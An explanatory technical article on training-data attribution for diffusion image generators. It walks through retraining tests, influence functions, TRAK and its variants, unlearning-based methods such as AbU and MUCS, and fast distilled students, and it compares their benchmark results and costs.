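Researchers can avoid retraining a large model by adding an image instead of removing one. Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) call this Attribution by Customization in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a known image, the exemplar, and linked it to a new token, V*. For an artistic style, they used about seven pictures on average. They then generated pictures from prompts containing V*, such as "A painting of flower in the style of V* art". The exemplar must have influenced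 these pictures, so the researchers knew the correct attribution in advance.

An attribution method has to find the exemplar among a million images from LAION. Wang and colleagues tested several image-recognition networks by using each one to rank the images by similarity to the generated picture. Without further training, the networks ranked between 19% and 55% of object exemplars in the top ten, and between 17% and 23% of style exemplars. A random ranking would put an exemplar there about once in 100,000 tries. Training the networks on other exemplars and the pictures made from them improved the results.

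Each round of fine-tuning took six minutes, so the team could make more than 18,000 models in a total of about 1,800 hours. Training Stable Diffusion from scratch that many times would have been impossible.

The test favours methods that detect a strong, recent influence. Fine-tuning gives the exemplar far more weight than one image has among hundreds of millions. The original training images also influence the picture, but the test counts them as wrong answers. To check whether the results carry over to larger sets, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on unrelated MS-COCO photographs. With up to 100 photographs, methods that did well on the exemplar test also tended to find the photographs (correlations of 0.79 to 0.89), but with 1,000 the correlation fell to 0.10.

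### Why a group's effect does not give credit to its members

Suppose the training set contains two photographs of the striped lighthouse instead of one. If only one is missing, the model can learn the stripes from the other, and the harbour painting stays the same. If both are missing, the loss on the painting rises by 10 units. The leave-one-out influence of each photograph is therefore 0, but the influence of the pair is 10.

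No pair of additive scores can fit these results. Scores of 0 and 0 wrongly imply that removing both photographs has no effect, and scores of 5 and 5 wrongly imply that removing just one has an effect.

The problem grows with the size of the group. In the tests on CIFAR-10 and on the cars and horses, researchers removed 1,000 images for each picture or set of pictures they wanted to change. A list of 1,000 could pass because 100 of its images matter and the other 900 do not. It could also pass if keeping any one of the 1,000 would be enough to preserve the picture. The test removes the whole list at once, so it can't distinguish these cases.

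Anyone who wants to pay artists for their influence therefore also needs a rule for dividing a shared effect. One candidate is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages an image's contribution over every order in which the images could join the training set. Whichever of the two lighthouse photographs joins first contributes 10 units and the other contributes nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 5, although its leave-one-out influence is 0. Retraining can't settle which figure is fair, because both are calculated from the same results. Reliable estimates of Shapley values also require thousands of trained models, according to Park and colleagues.

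## How is influence estimated from gradients?

Gradient-based methods estimate the effect of leaving out a training image without training a new model. They estimate how the trained weights would change if the image counted slightly less in training, then how that change would affect the output. Their basic tool is the influence function, which comes from robust statistics. According to Mlodozeniec and colleagues, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang first used it for data attribution in deep learning in 2017.

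### From an image's weight to its influence

Let θ stand for the model's weights, ℓ(θ, xᵢ) for the loss on training image xᵢ, and L(θ) for the average loss over all N training images. To make image i count slightly less, subtract a small multiple δ of its loss:

L(θ) − δ · ℓ(θ, xᵢ)

When δ reaches 1/N, the image drops out of the training loss entirely. Training ends where the gradient is zero, so the new weights must satisfy

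∇L(θ) = δ · ∇ℓ(θ, xᵢ)

Before the change, both sides were zero. If the weights then move by a small amount Δθ, the left side becomes about H · Δθ. Here H is the curvature matrix, which contains the second derivatives of L and describes how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. With gᵢ for the image's gradient, this gives

H · Δθ ≈ δ · gᵢ,  so  Δθ ≈ δ · H⁻¹gᵢ

Now let m be a measurement of the output, such as the loss on a generated picture, and let g(m) be its gradient. The measurement changes by g(m) · Δθ. Setting δ to 1/N gives the estimated effect of removing image i:

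change in m ≈ (1/N) · g(m) · H⁻¹gᵢ

The factor 1/N is the same for every image, so it does not affect the ranking. If m is the loss on the picture, a positive influence means the model would denoise the picture less well without image i.

Suppose a model has two weights, the output's gradient is (1, 1), and the curvature is 2 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second.

| Training image | Gradient | Plain dot product | H⁻¹ × gradient | Influence |
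|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.5 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 |
| B | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.4 | (0.05, 0.6) | 0.65 |

The plain dot product ranks A first, but the influence function ranks B first because B pushes mainly on the second weight. The training loss rises steeply when the first weight moves, so the rest of the data limits how far that weight can move. The loss rises less steeply for the second weight, so the same push moves it four times as far.

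The formula is approximate because it extends a straight line from a small change to a complete removal. Suppose a model with one weight learns the average of ten numbers by minimising half the squared error. The average is 5, and one of the numbers is 14. The influence function predicts that removing the 14 moves the weight by (5 − 14)/10, to 4.1, but the correct value is 4. The error grows for larger groups. If five of the ten numbers average 7, removing all five moves the weight from 5 to 3, but the formula predicts 4. In this example the formula predicts half the true movement for every group of five, so it would still rank the groups correctly. This is one reason a method can have a good LDS, which compares only ranks, and still get the sizes of effects wrong.

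### What goes wrong in a large network

The curvature matrix has one row and one column per weight. The small U-Net that Zheng and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 35.7 million weights, so its matrix would have about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take 5 petabytes, and the program would still have to invert the matrix.

The derivation also assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss. A neural network's loss has many low points, and training usually stops before reaching any of them exactly. The curvature may be zero or negative in some directions, which makes the inverse of the curvature matrix unstable or meaningless. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number to every entry on the matrix's diagonal.

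Damping can change the ranking. Adding 3 to both curvatures in the example gives 5 and 3.5. The influences become 0.109 for A and 0.106 for B, so A is first again. Heavy damping makes the damped curvatures nearly equal in all directions, which brings the result back towards the plain dot product.

A diffusion model's loss is an average over noise levels and samples of noise, so a gradient from one sample at one level is a poor estimate of the full loss's gradient. Zheng and colleagues averaged over 10 or 100 evenly spaced levels, with one sample of noise at each. Randomness in training also affects any score computed from a single model.

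### Random projections

TRAK, the 2023 method whose paper proposed the LDS, deals with the size of the matrix by shrinking the gradients first. It treats the network as if its output were a linear function of the weights near their trained values. Then it multiplies each gradient by a random matrix P with far fewer columns than rows:

φᵢ = Pᵀgᵢ

Projections of this kind approximately preserve dot products. Zheng and colleagues shortened each gradient from 35.7 million numbers to 32,768, about a thousandth of the length. If Φ is the table with one shortened gradient per row, and φ is the shortened gradient of the output, then

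score of image i = φ · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ

The matrix ΦᵀΦ replaces the curvature. It has about 1.1 billion entries and takes up about 4 gigabytes. TRAK was designed for classifiers, and its full formula includes a factor for how badly the model classified image i. That factor drops out when the measured output is the training loss. TRAK can average the scores over several trained models to reduce the effect of chance.

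### One score for each denoising step

*The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) adapted TRAK to diffusion models. Its method, Journey TRAK, gives every training image a separate score for each denoising step. At a given step, it takes the denoiser's current estimate of the clean picture, adds noise at that step's level, and computes the model's loss in removing that noise. It uses the gradient of this loss for the generated picture, and the gradient of the ordinary training loss, averaged over random noise levels, for the training images.

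Georgiev and colleagues score influence at individual steps because a feature often forms within a short stretch of the process. When a CIFAR-10 model drew a horse, for example, the chance that the finished picture would show one rose steeply as the noise level fell from 650 to 500 out of 1,000. From about level 575 onward, the training images with the most positive influence were also horses. Once the horse was nearly certain, horses appeared among the images with the most *negative* influence too. The researchers suggest that nothing could steer the picture away from a horse by then, so these images steered it away from other features, such as a particular colour. The same training image can also help at one step and hinder at another, which a single score for the whole picture would hide.

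The study used 100 models trained on CIFAR-10, and text-to-image models trained on the captioned photographs of MS COCO. Computing the linear datamodeling score (LDS) required training another five models on each of 100 random halves of each dataset. Only TRAK's scores predicted the results of retraining throughout the denoising process, although on CIFAR-10 pixel similarity did about as well in the early steps.

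In another test, Georgiev and colleagues removed up to 1,000 of the top-ranked images for noise level 400 and retrained the model. They used the retrained model only between levels 400 and 300, and the original model for all other levels. This changed the distribution of finished pictures more than removing the images most similar in pixels or CLIP embeddings did.

Training dozens of models is the most computationally demanding step. After that, each new picture needs only its own gradients. Journey TRAK does poorly at explaining the finished picture as a whole. Zheng and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.122 for it on pictures of cars and horses, using one model and 100 noise levels, compared with 0.159 for plain TRAK. They had expected this, since the method is meant for noisy images.

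### Why some denoising steps dominate

A single score for the finished picture has to combine many noise levels, and gradients are much longer at some levels than at others. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* using TracIn, a simpler score that leaves out curvature. TracIn adds up the dot products of the two gradients at several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Each training image gets one random noise level in each pass through the data, and their version of TracIn calculates the image's gradient at that same level.

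In a model trained on 10,000 paintings, gradients tended to be longest at the noisier levels. Xie and colleagues took 500 paintings with scores close to zero for a given picture and recalculated each score at the noise level where that painting's gradient was longest. On average, the paintings rose 4,287 places in the ranking by size of influence. A painting could therefore look important because of the noise level that happened to be used for it.

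The proposed correction, Diffusion-ReTrac, divides every gradient by its length, so that only direction counts. Suppose the output's gradient has length 1. Image A's gradient also has length 1 and points in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9. Image B's gradient has length 10 and a cosine of 0.2. The dot products are 0.9 for A and 2 for B, so B is rated more influential. After the division they are 0.9 and 0.2, so A is rated more influential.

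Without the correction, the same few training images kept appearing for unrelated pictures. Xie and colleagues listed the ten top-ranked images for each of 16 pictures and counted the distinct images among the 160 entries.

| Training set | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 31% | 96% |
| Paintings | 29% | 81% |
| Small everyday images (CIFAR-10) | 73% | 86% |

Another test used a model trained on 5,000 images of aeroplanes and 200 of handwritten zeros. The uncorrected method often put zeros at the top of the list of influential training images for an aeroplane, and the correction largely stopped this.

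Varied lists are not necessarily accurate, since random lists would also overlap very little. Dividing by length can also discard real information, because a long gradient may reflect how unusual an image is. Zheng and colleagues tested two earlier methods that adjust influence scores for the size of an image's gradient, and neither had a clearly better LDS than TRAK. But those methods adjust for the image's gradient as a whole rather than separately at each noise level.

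### An unjustified objective that scored better

When Zheng and colleagues applied TRAK to finished pictures, they began with the obvious choice. The model had learned by minimising the training loss, and their LDS benchmark measured the same loss, so they differentiated that. Then they discovered by accident that other quantities worked better. Their method, D-TRAK, differentiates the squared size of the predicted noise and ignores the true noise altogether. If e is the prediction, ε the true noise and ∇e the gradient of the prediction, the two choices are

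training loss ‖e − ε‖²:  gradient 2(e − ε) · ∇e

squared prediction ‖e‖²:  gradient 2e · ∇e

The second is what the gradient would be if the right answer were always zero. There is no theoretical reason to prefer it, but on the cars and horses, with 1,000 noise levels, it raised the LDS from 0.155 to 0.239. Even the plain average of all the predicted values reached 0.215. The loss with the weights derived from diffusion theory, which Ho and colleagues had dropped, reached only 0.058.

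Zheng and colleagues then tried a series of mixtures, replacing the factor e − ε with

η · e − (1 − η) · ε

At η = 0.5 the mixture is the training loss, apart from a constant. It had the lowest LDS of all the mixtures, and the score rose towards both ends of the range. Multiplying ∇e by the true noise alone also scored higher. A suspected reason is that the difference e − ε loses information about ∇e. In a well-trained model the prediction is close to the true noise, so the two terms nearly cancel.

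D-TRAK also needed less computation. Its LDS with 10 noise levels was higher than TRAK's with 100, which took ten times as many gradients. D-TRAK worked best with the final weights, whereas TRAK did better with an earlier checkpoint that a user could identify only by building an LDS benchmark. With the best checkpoint and 1,000 noise levels, TRAK did about as well as D-TRAK on paintings, so the gap is partly due to settings that suited D-TRAK better.

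Zheng and colleagues take the result to show that a method derived from simplified assumptions can perform worse when the loss has many low points. Two replies followed, one about the curvature and one about the loss.

### A better estimate of the curvature

Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that changing the objective in TRAK changes both the gradients and ΦᵀΦ, the substitute for the curvature that TRAK builds from them.

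An example with one weight, θ, shows why the substitute can be poor. Suppose the prediction is e = 2θ and the loss is (e − ε)², where ε is the true noise. The second derivative is 8 whatever the value of ε. TRAK's substitute is the square of the gradient 4(e − ε), which is 0.16 if the prediction error is 0.1 and 16 if the error is 1. Prediction errors vary from image to image and between noise levels, so the substitute can affect the ranking, which it would not do if the errors were the same everywhere.

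Their own method uses a different approximation, the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which treats the network's prediction as a linear function of the weights but keeps the exact curvature of the squared error. The true noise doesn't appear in this matrix, so D-TRAK's change of target wouldn't affect it. In the example, the matrix gives the correct value, 8.

K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, reduces the curvature matrix to a manageable size. It ignores interactions between layers and describes each layer by two smaller matrices, one calculated from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block of the curvature matrix has a trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have 2 million in total.

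They tested this on generated pictures from models trained on CIFAR-10, its two-class subset and paintings. The method had a higher LDS than TRAK in every setting. When it differentiated the ordinary training loss, it also did better than D-TRAK. On the two CIFAR datasets, removing the 2% or 10% of training images it ranked highest raised the loss on the generated picture more than removing those ranked highest by the other methods.

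It was also less sensitive to damping. Almost any sufficiently small value worked, while TRAK and D-TRAK often failed completely if the value was too small. Choosing a good value requires retraining many models to measure the LDS, which is rarely practical outside a research benchmark.

All these calculations ran on a single graphics processor. K-FAC still needs more memory than the model's weights. It also compares full gradients. In the CIFAR-10 U-Net that Zheng and colleagues used, comparing an output with a training image therefore involves 35.7 million numbers, instead of TRAK's 32,768. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reduced the storage by keeping the gradients at lower numerical precision.

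Their results suggest that D-TRAK did better largely because it compensated for a bad estimate of the curvature. But when they changed only the type of curvature inside their own method, the LDS changed fairly little, although K-FAC may already repair one of the faults in TRAK's estimate. They also found, as with D-TRAK, that the gradient the theory calls for wasn't always the best one. To predict changes in the loss with the theoretical weights, the gradient of the plain training loss worked better than the gradient of the weighted loss. To predict the loss at one noise level, the gradient from a noisier level was often as good or better.

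The influence function also often predicted that removing a group of images would lower the loss on the generated picture, but in practice the loss mostly rose. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore recommend the method for exploring a model and choosing data, but consider it too inaccurate for copyright disputes that depend on the size of an effect.

### Comparing predictions instead of losses

The second reply is that the loss is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose that the true noise at two pixels is (0.5, 0.5). The original model predicts (1, 0), and a model trained without some image predicts (0, 1). Both have a loss of 0.5, so comparing their losses would show no effect from removing the image. D-TRAK uses the squared norm of the prediction, which is 1 in both cases and so doesn't show the change either. The squared distance between the two predictions does show it, because it is 2.

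Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, therefore proposed to estimate that distance directly. Their method, DAS, differentiates the predicted noise itself. In simplified form, with gᵢ now the gradient of the prediction on training image i, rᵢ the error of that prediction, g the gradient of the prediction on the generated picture, and C the sum of the products gᵢgᵢᵀ over the training set, the score is

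score of image i = ‖ g · C⁻¹gᵢrᵢ / (1 − gᵢ · C⁻¹gᵢ) ‖²

The denominator corrects for the image's own contribution to C. In the example with ten numbers, C is 10 and every gᵢ is 1, so the denominator is 0.9. Dividing the predicted movement of −0.9 by 0.9 gives −1, the exact answer.

DAS measures influence as a squared distance, which is never negative, so it can estimate how much a training image mattered but not whether that image made the model more or less likely to generate the picture.

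To test their argument about the loss, Lin and colleagues generated 60 pictures, removed 1,000 random training images, retrained the model, and generated the pictures again from the same noise. The pixel-by-pixel change in the pictures had a correlation of 0.485 with the change in predicted noise and 0.257 with the change in loss. They suggest that D-TRAK succeeds because its objective leaves out the true noise, which removes one source of error. They add, however, that this objective reduces the whole prediction to a single number.

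The table gives the LDS of each method for generated pictures. All the methods used a single trained model and 100 noise levels. The two sets of paintings had 5,000 and 12,500 images, and the model was a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion.

| Method | Cars and horses | CIFAR-10 | Paintings, 2 styles | Paintings, 5 styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journey TRAK | 0.122 | 0.073 | 0.114 | 0.133 |
| TRAK | 0.159 | 0.103 | 0.200 | 0.195 |
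| D-TRAK | 0.257 | 0.161 | 0.265 | 0.239 |
| DAS | 0.307 | 0.237 | 0.323 | 0.328 |

DAS did best even though the benchmark measured changes in the training loss, which DAS doesn't differentiate. The CIFAR-10 scores may be too low for all the methods, because the benchmark used only one trained model per subset for that dataset.

Lin and colleagues also removed the 1,000 top-ranked images for each picture. For the cars and horses, the pixel distance between the old and new pictures was 10.58 with DAS, compared with medians of 8.97 with D-TRAK and 5.90 with TRAK. Mlodozeniec and colleagues worked on K-FAC influence at the same time, and neither team compared its method with the other's, so these results don't establish whether DAS or K-FAC influence is better.

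DAS with 10 noise levels did better than D-TRAK with 100 on both sets of paintings, but not on the CIFAR datasets. Lin and colleagues tried several other ways to save computation, and using only the gradients from the enlarging half of the U-Net gave competitive results. Normalising gradients across noise levels before averaging them raised the LDS of both DAS and D-TRAK, which supports Xie and colleagues' finding that large gradients at some noise levels distort the scores.

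### Later developments and the remaining cost

These methods are no longer the state of the art, but researchers still use them for comparison. *FrED* (2026), for example, includes Journey TRAK, D-TRAK and DAS among its baselines. Serrà and colleagues' unlearning method has done better than gradient-based methods in removal tests. Concept-TRAK extends the gradient approach to single concepts.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) calculates directly how a change in the training data would alter the score and the generated sample, without estimating how the weights would move. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines influence as the expected difference in the score, rather than the loss, at noisy versions of the picture. This definition is close to the idea behind DAS.

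Even the version of these gradient methods that needs the least computation requires a gradient for every training image. OpenAI used 250 million images for the decoder in the DALL·E 2 paper. At 10 noise levels per image, that would mean 2.5 billion gradient calculations, and storing 32,768 numbers per image would take about 33 terabytes. Lin and colleagues tested a shortcut in which CLIP first picks the 1,000 training images most similar to the output, and every other image gets a score of zero. It worked well on the cars and horses, but it would miss any image that influenced the picture without resembling it.

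## How is influence estimated by unlearning, and how is it made fast?

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain data. It could replace retraining in a leave-one-out test by making the model unlearn one training image, then checking how much worse it denoises the generated picture. But this would take a separate round of unlearning for every training image. In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) instead make the model unlearn the generated picture once, then look for the training images that it now denoises worse.

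### Unlearning the output

Their method, Attribution by Unlearning (AbU), works in three steps:

1. Change the weights so that the loss on the generated picture rises.
2. Measure the loss on every training image, with both the original and the changed weights.
3. Rank the training images by how much their loss has risen.

Raising the loss on one picture without any restraint would also destroy unrelated knowledge. AbU therefore adds a penalty and minimises

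−ℓ(θ, output) + (N/2) · (θ − θ₀)ᵀ F (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights, N for the number of training images, and F for the Fisher information matrix, which plays the part of the curvature matrix H in an influence function. The penalty approximates the rise in the total loss on the training set, so it is largest for weights that the rest of the data depends on. To save memory, AbU keeps only the diagonal of F, which is the average squared gradient of each weight. If g is the gradient of the loss on the output and α a step size, one step of unlearning gives

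θ = θ₀ + (α/N) · F⁻¹g

In the earlier example with two weights, the penalty changes which image ranks first. The output's gradient was (1, 1) and the curvatures were 2 and 0.5, so F⁻¹g is (0.5, 2). A step of a tenth of that moves the weights by (0.05, 0.2). The loss on image A, whose gradient is (0.4, 0.1), rises by about 0.04, and the loss on image B, whose gradient is (0.1, 0.3), rises by about 0.065, so B ranks first. Without the penalty, the weights would move by (0.1, 0.1), the losses on A and B would rise by 0.05 and 0.04, and A would rank first.

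AbU changes only the matrices that produce keys and values in cross-attention. This gave better attributions than changing all the weights. Wang and colleagues checked what the model forgot by regenerating pictures after unlearning. The pixel error was 0.093 for the target picture and 0.022 for other pictures. Unlearning without the penalty changed the target less (0.081) and the other pictures more (0.033).

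### Why the reversal is an approximation

The rises of 0.04 and 0.065 are exactly a tenth of the values the influence function gave for A and B. For a very small step, AbU's score is proportional to gᵢ · F⁻¹g, which is the influence function with F in place of H. Because F is symmetric, it makes no difference whether we use the training image to change the weights and measure the effect on the output, or use the output to change the weights and measure the effect on the training image.

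In practice, AbU takes larger steps and measures the actual losses instead of extrapolating linearly. This can capture effects that an influence function misses, but the symmetry no longer holds exactly. The output was also never in the training set, so there is no retrained model that the changed weights should match.

Unlearning also differs from leave-one-out when training images are redundant. In the earlier example, neither of the two lighthouse photographs had any leave-one-out influence on the harbour painting. Unlearning the painting would probably raise the loss on both photographs, so both would score highly. A high score is evidence that the image and the output rely on the same weights, which is a weaker claim than that the output needs the image.

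To test AbU by retraining, Wang and colleagues used a latent diffusion model trained on the 118,287 captioned photographs of MS-COCO. For each of 110 generated pictures and each of twelve methods, they removed the images the method ranked highest and trained a new model from scratch. The MS-COCO experiments took about 77,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) in total.

Removing 1,000 images chosen by AbU raised the loss on the generated picture by 0.0067, compared with 0.0066 for D-TRAK, 0.0056 for similarity in DINO, an image-recognition network, and 0.0035 for random removal. AbU without the penalty did no better than random removal. D-TRAK's removals changed the picture's pixels more than AbU's did (0.064 against 0.057), so AbU was roughly level with the best gradient method in this test. AbU did better than D-TRAK on versions of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on known exemplars,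 particularly for artists' styles.

### Mirrored unlearning with consistent noise

In May 2026, Serrà and colleagues at Sony AI changed both the unlearning and the scoring. Their method is called MUCS, for mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew. In place of the Fisher penalty, it continues to train the model on real training images while raising the loss on the output:

loss = average training loss − 0.2 · min(loss on output, L₀)

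L₀ is the loss of an untrained network with random weights. Because of the cap, raising the loss on the output above L₀ does not improve the unlearning objective. Unlearning stops when this loss reaches 95% of L₀, so pictures that are harder to unlearn get more steps.

The scoring has to deal with the fact that a diffusion loss depends heavily on the random noise. If one sample of noise gives a training image a loss of 0.30 and another gives 0.35, a rise of 0.01 due to unlearning is invisible unless both measurements use the same noise. MUCS therefore uses the same 100 pairs of noise level and noise sample for both models and for all training images. With ℓ₁ as the loss before unlearning and ℓ₂ as the loss afterwards, the score is

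score = average of (ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)/(ℓ₂ + ℓ₁)

A rise in loss from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a score of 0.33, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.09. The division prevents images with a high loss from dominating the ranking. The noise levels come from the schedule used to generate the picture, excluding the last 30%, which affects only small details.

On captioned photographs, how the losses are compared mattered more than how the model unlearns. Using independent noise lowered the average result by 19.0%, plain subtraction by 5.7%, and unlearning for a fixed number of steps without L₀ by 4.2%.

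The unlearning method MUCS had the best results in the removal tests covered earlier, while AbU averaged only 0.51 to 0.55, little better than random selection. AbU's low scores conflict with Wang and colleagues' results. However, Serrà and colleagues used a different kind of model, a diffusion transformer that works on pixels, and tuned AbU's settings only on CIFAR-10, so the settings may have been poor for the other datasets.

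AbU's lists for two different outputs also shared 26–40% of their images, compared with 2% for random lists and 3–4% for MUCS. The test removes the images listed for 20 outputs at once, so overlap between lists reduces the total number removed, which may have lowered AbU's score further.

### When methods disagree

Serrà and colleagues compared the paintings that eight methods ranked highest. Of the 28 pairs of methods, only two shared more than 35% of their images. The table gives some of the results.

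| Methods | Shared images |
|---|---|
| D-TRAK and DAS | 60.7% |
| MUCS and D-TRAK | 36.0% |
| MUCS and DAS | 32.5% |
| CLIP similarity and DINO similarity | 28.2% |
| MUCS and CLIP similarity | 19.9% |
| MUCS and AbU | 6.3% |

The MUCS and DAS lists each contain about 1,000 paintings, and about 325 are on both. Yet removing either list changes the pictures much more than removing random paintings does. This is possible because many paintings can support the same style, so removing any of several different sets may weaken it.

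A removal test can therefore confirm that a list matters, but not that it is the only such list or the best one. If a company paid the owners of the 1,000 top-ranked paintings, about two thirds of the payments would be for different paintings after a switch from DAS to MUCS. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that a list is the best one either. D-TRAK and DAS share much of their mathematics, so they may make the same mistakes.

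Combining the rankings helps only sometimes. A weighted combination of seven methods raised the average result on captioned photographs from 0.757, for MUCS alone, to 0.801. On paintings it rose from 0.843 to 0.859, but on CIFAR-10 it fell from 0.897 to 0.834. Someone with a new model wouldn't know whether combining would help or hurt without retraining the model. It is best to treat a single ranking as a list of candidates for further checks.

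### Leaving out a whole group

*GUDA* (ICML 2026) estimates what would happen if an entire group of images, such as those in one style, were missing from the training set. It makes the model unlearn the group's training images rather than the output. This is practical because there are far fewer groups than images. Ten artistic styles, for example, need only ten unlearned models.

GUDA prepares an unlearned model for each group in advance by briefly training the original model further to behave as if that group had been left out. For a generated picture, it then compares the evidence lower bound (ELBO) under the original model and each unlearned one. The ELBO is a lower limit on the log probability that a model assigns to a picture, and it can be calculated from denoising errors. If the ELBO falls most under the model that unlearned the Impressionist paintings, GUDA ranks Impressionism as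 the most influential group. Each new picture requires only these comparisons because the unlearning is already done.

In experiments on object categories and artistic styles, *GUDA* identified the most influential groups more reliably than visual similarity or methods that score individual images, and it was much faster than retraining. It can also detect the joint effect of a group, such as the 500 harbour scenes. However, someone has to choose the groups beforehand, and the method's accuracy depends on how closely an unlearned model resembles one trained without the group.

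### From hours to milliseconds

On MS-COCO, AbU's unlearning step takes about two minutes, but measuring the loss on every training image brings the total for a query to 2.28 hours on one processor. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, from November 2025, the same five researchers trained an image embedding to reproduce the slow method's rankings, so that attribution becomes a nearest-neighbour search.

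Their teacher is AbU+, a version of AbU that replaces the diagonal of F with a more accurate approximation related to K-FAC. They generated 5,000 pictures and, for each one, found the 10,000 most similar training images in DINO's embedding space. Ranking these images with AbU+ gave 50 million ranks and took 1,250 GPU-hours.

The student is a small network that turns an image's DINO features and its caption's CLIP features into an embedding of 768 numbers. It is trained so that the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a generated image and a training image predicts the training image's rank. In 10% of cases, the training image comes from outside the 10,000 neighbours and automatically gets the worst rank, which teaches the student to reject unrelated images. After training, the program embeds the whole training set once, so each new query needs only one embedding and one search.

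The researchers repeated the retraining test on the same 110 pictures, removing the top 500 or 4,000 images. The last two columns give the resulting rise in loss, in thousandths.

| Method | Time per query | Storage | 500 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbU+ | 2.28 hours | 1.9 GB | 5.83 | 10.70 |
| D-TRAK | 46.7 seconds | 30 GB | 5.44 | 9.59 |
| Trained embedding | 0.0187 seconds | 354 MB | 5.28 | 9.35 |
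| Same features, untrained | 0.0186 seconds | 578 MB | 4.88 | 8.02 |
| Random removal | – | – | 3.51 | 3.47 |

The trained embedding is about 2,500 times faster than D-TRAK and more than 400,000 times faster than AbU+. Generating one of these pictures takes 21.5 seconds, far longer than attributing it with the embedding.

With 500 images removed, the embedding achieved 76% of the teacher's advantage over random removal, but the untrained features already achieved 59%. The embedding did less well when the researchers compared the pictures themselves. Removing the images it selected produced a pixel error of 0.048 between old and new pictures, compared with 0.059 for D-TRAK's selection and 0.041 for random removal.

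### The test on Stable Diffusion

The researchers also applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.4, using LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. AbU+ could not process that many, so for each test picture they used CLIP to retrieve the 100,000 closest images and ranked only those with AbU+. This took 15 hours per picture, and at that rate ranking the full collection would take 60,000 hours. Preparing the student's training examples took 15,150 GPU-hours, and training the student took 6.

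Training made the embedding better at predicting AbU+'s rankings, and its accuracy was still improving when the examples ran out. But the researchers did not retrain Stable Diffusion, so they could not check whether removing the top-ranked images from its training set changes the pictures it generates. The experiment is therefore evidence that a student model can imitate AbU+ on a large model, but not that AbU+ finds the influential images there.

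AbU+'s results on Stable Diffusion give some reason for doubt, because it tended to choose images with captions related to the prompt, even if they looked different from the output. For a prompt that mentioned magical owls, it selected scenes full of owls, although the generated picture contained none. These images may have influenced the picture through the word "owls". Or AbU+ may overrate captions because it changes only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters the denoiser.

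### TID and its student

*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, from September 2026, introduced a different teacher, called TID. It uses gradients instead of unlearning, and defines the influence of training image i as

influence of i = average of ‖s(xₜ) − s₋ᵢ(xₜ)‖²

Here xₜ is the generated picture with noise added, s is the score from the original model, and s₋ᵢ is the score from a model trained without image i. The average covers many noise levels, from the finished picture to pure noise. TID measures the score because the score steers each denoising step.

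Retraining for every image is impossible, so TID estimates the quantity as

influence of i ≈ average of (g · C⁻¹gᵢ)²

Here g and gᵢ are the gradients of the sum of the values in the network's output, for the generated picture and the training image respectively, and C is a K-FAC approximation of the curvature. TID also normalises the gradients and, like MUCS, uses the same noise throughout. With independent noise, its average result on CIFAR-10 fell by 9.2%. Because of the square, TID's scores, like those of DAS, are never negative.

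TID's student model, TIDE, adds up the activations from the diffusion transformer's 12 blocks and condenses them into 768 numbers, so it doesn't need a separate image-recognition network. TID can score all the pairs in a batch of 128 with only one forward and one backward pass per image. This lets it supply the correct rankings while TIDE trains, without millions of ranks being prepared in advance.

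The researchers used Serrà and colleagues' removal test, in which random selection scores 0.5.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Paintings | Captioned photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

The standard errors range from 0.01 to 0.03, so the student's lead over its teacher on CIFAR-10 may be due to chance. TIDE matches MUCS closely and takes milliseconds per query. The tests used pictures of at most 64 × 64 pixels and did not include Stable Diffusion or LAION. Each trained student works only for one model and its dataset.

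### What the fast versions inherit

A student trained to copy a ranking also copies its mistakes. If AbU+ overrates images with similar captions, its student will too, and this shared error will raise the score on a test of agreement between them. TIDE's rankings for generated pictures had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.89 with those of its teacher, TID. TIDE therefore reproduces most of TID's order, but the correlation doesn't show whether that order is right.

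The choice of the student's training examples can add errors. AbU+ scores only the 10,000 neighbours and trains its student to give every other image the worst rank. The student may therefore give too low a rank to images that influence a picture without resembling it, such as the blue circles that helped the model learn to generate blue triangles in Okawa and colleagues' experiment. TIDE avoids this error because it trains on random batches.

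Both students also learn only the order of the images, not the size of their influence. The ranking could be the same whether one image accounts for nearly all the influence or a million images each account for a tiny part. Training the AbU+ student to predict the actual scores instead reduced its accuracy at finding the teacher's top 1,000 images from 0.724 to 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. A ranking alone therefore can't be used to set payments in proportion to influence.

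### The cost for one million images

A training set of one million images would be 8.45 times as large as the MS-COCO training set. If training time grows in proportion, training one model would take roughly 135 hours instead of 16. Retraining without each image in turn would then take about 135 million GPU-hours, or about 15,000 years on one GPU.

| Method | Preparation | Each query | 10,000 queries |
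|---|---|---|---|
| AbU+ | curvature estimate | 19 hours | 193,000 hours |
| MUCS | none | 8 hours | 80,000 hours |
| Student of AbU+ | 1,250 hours | 0.2 seconds | 1,250 hours |
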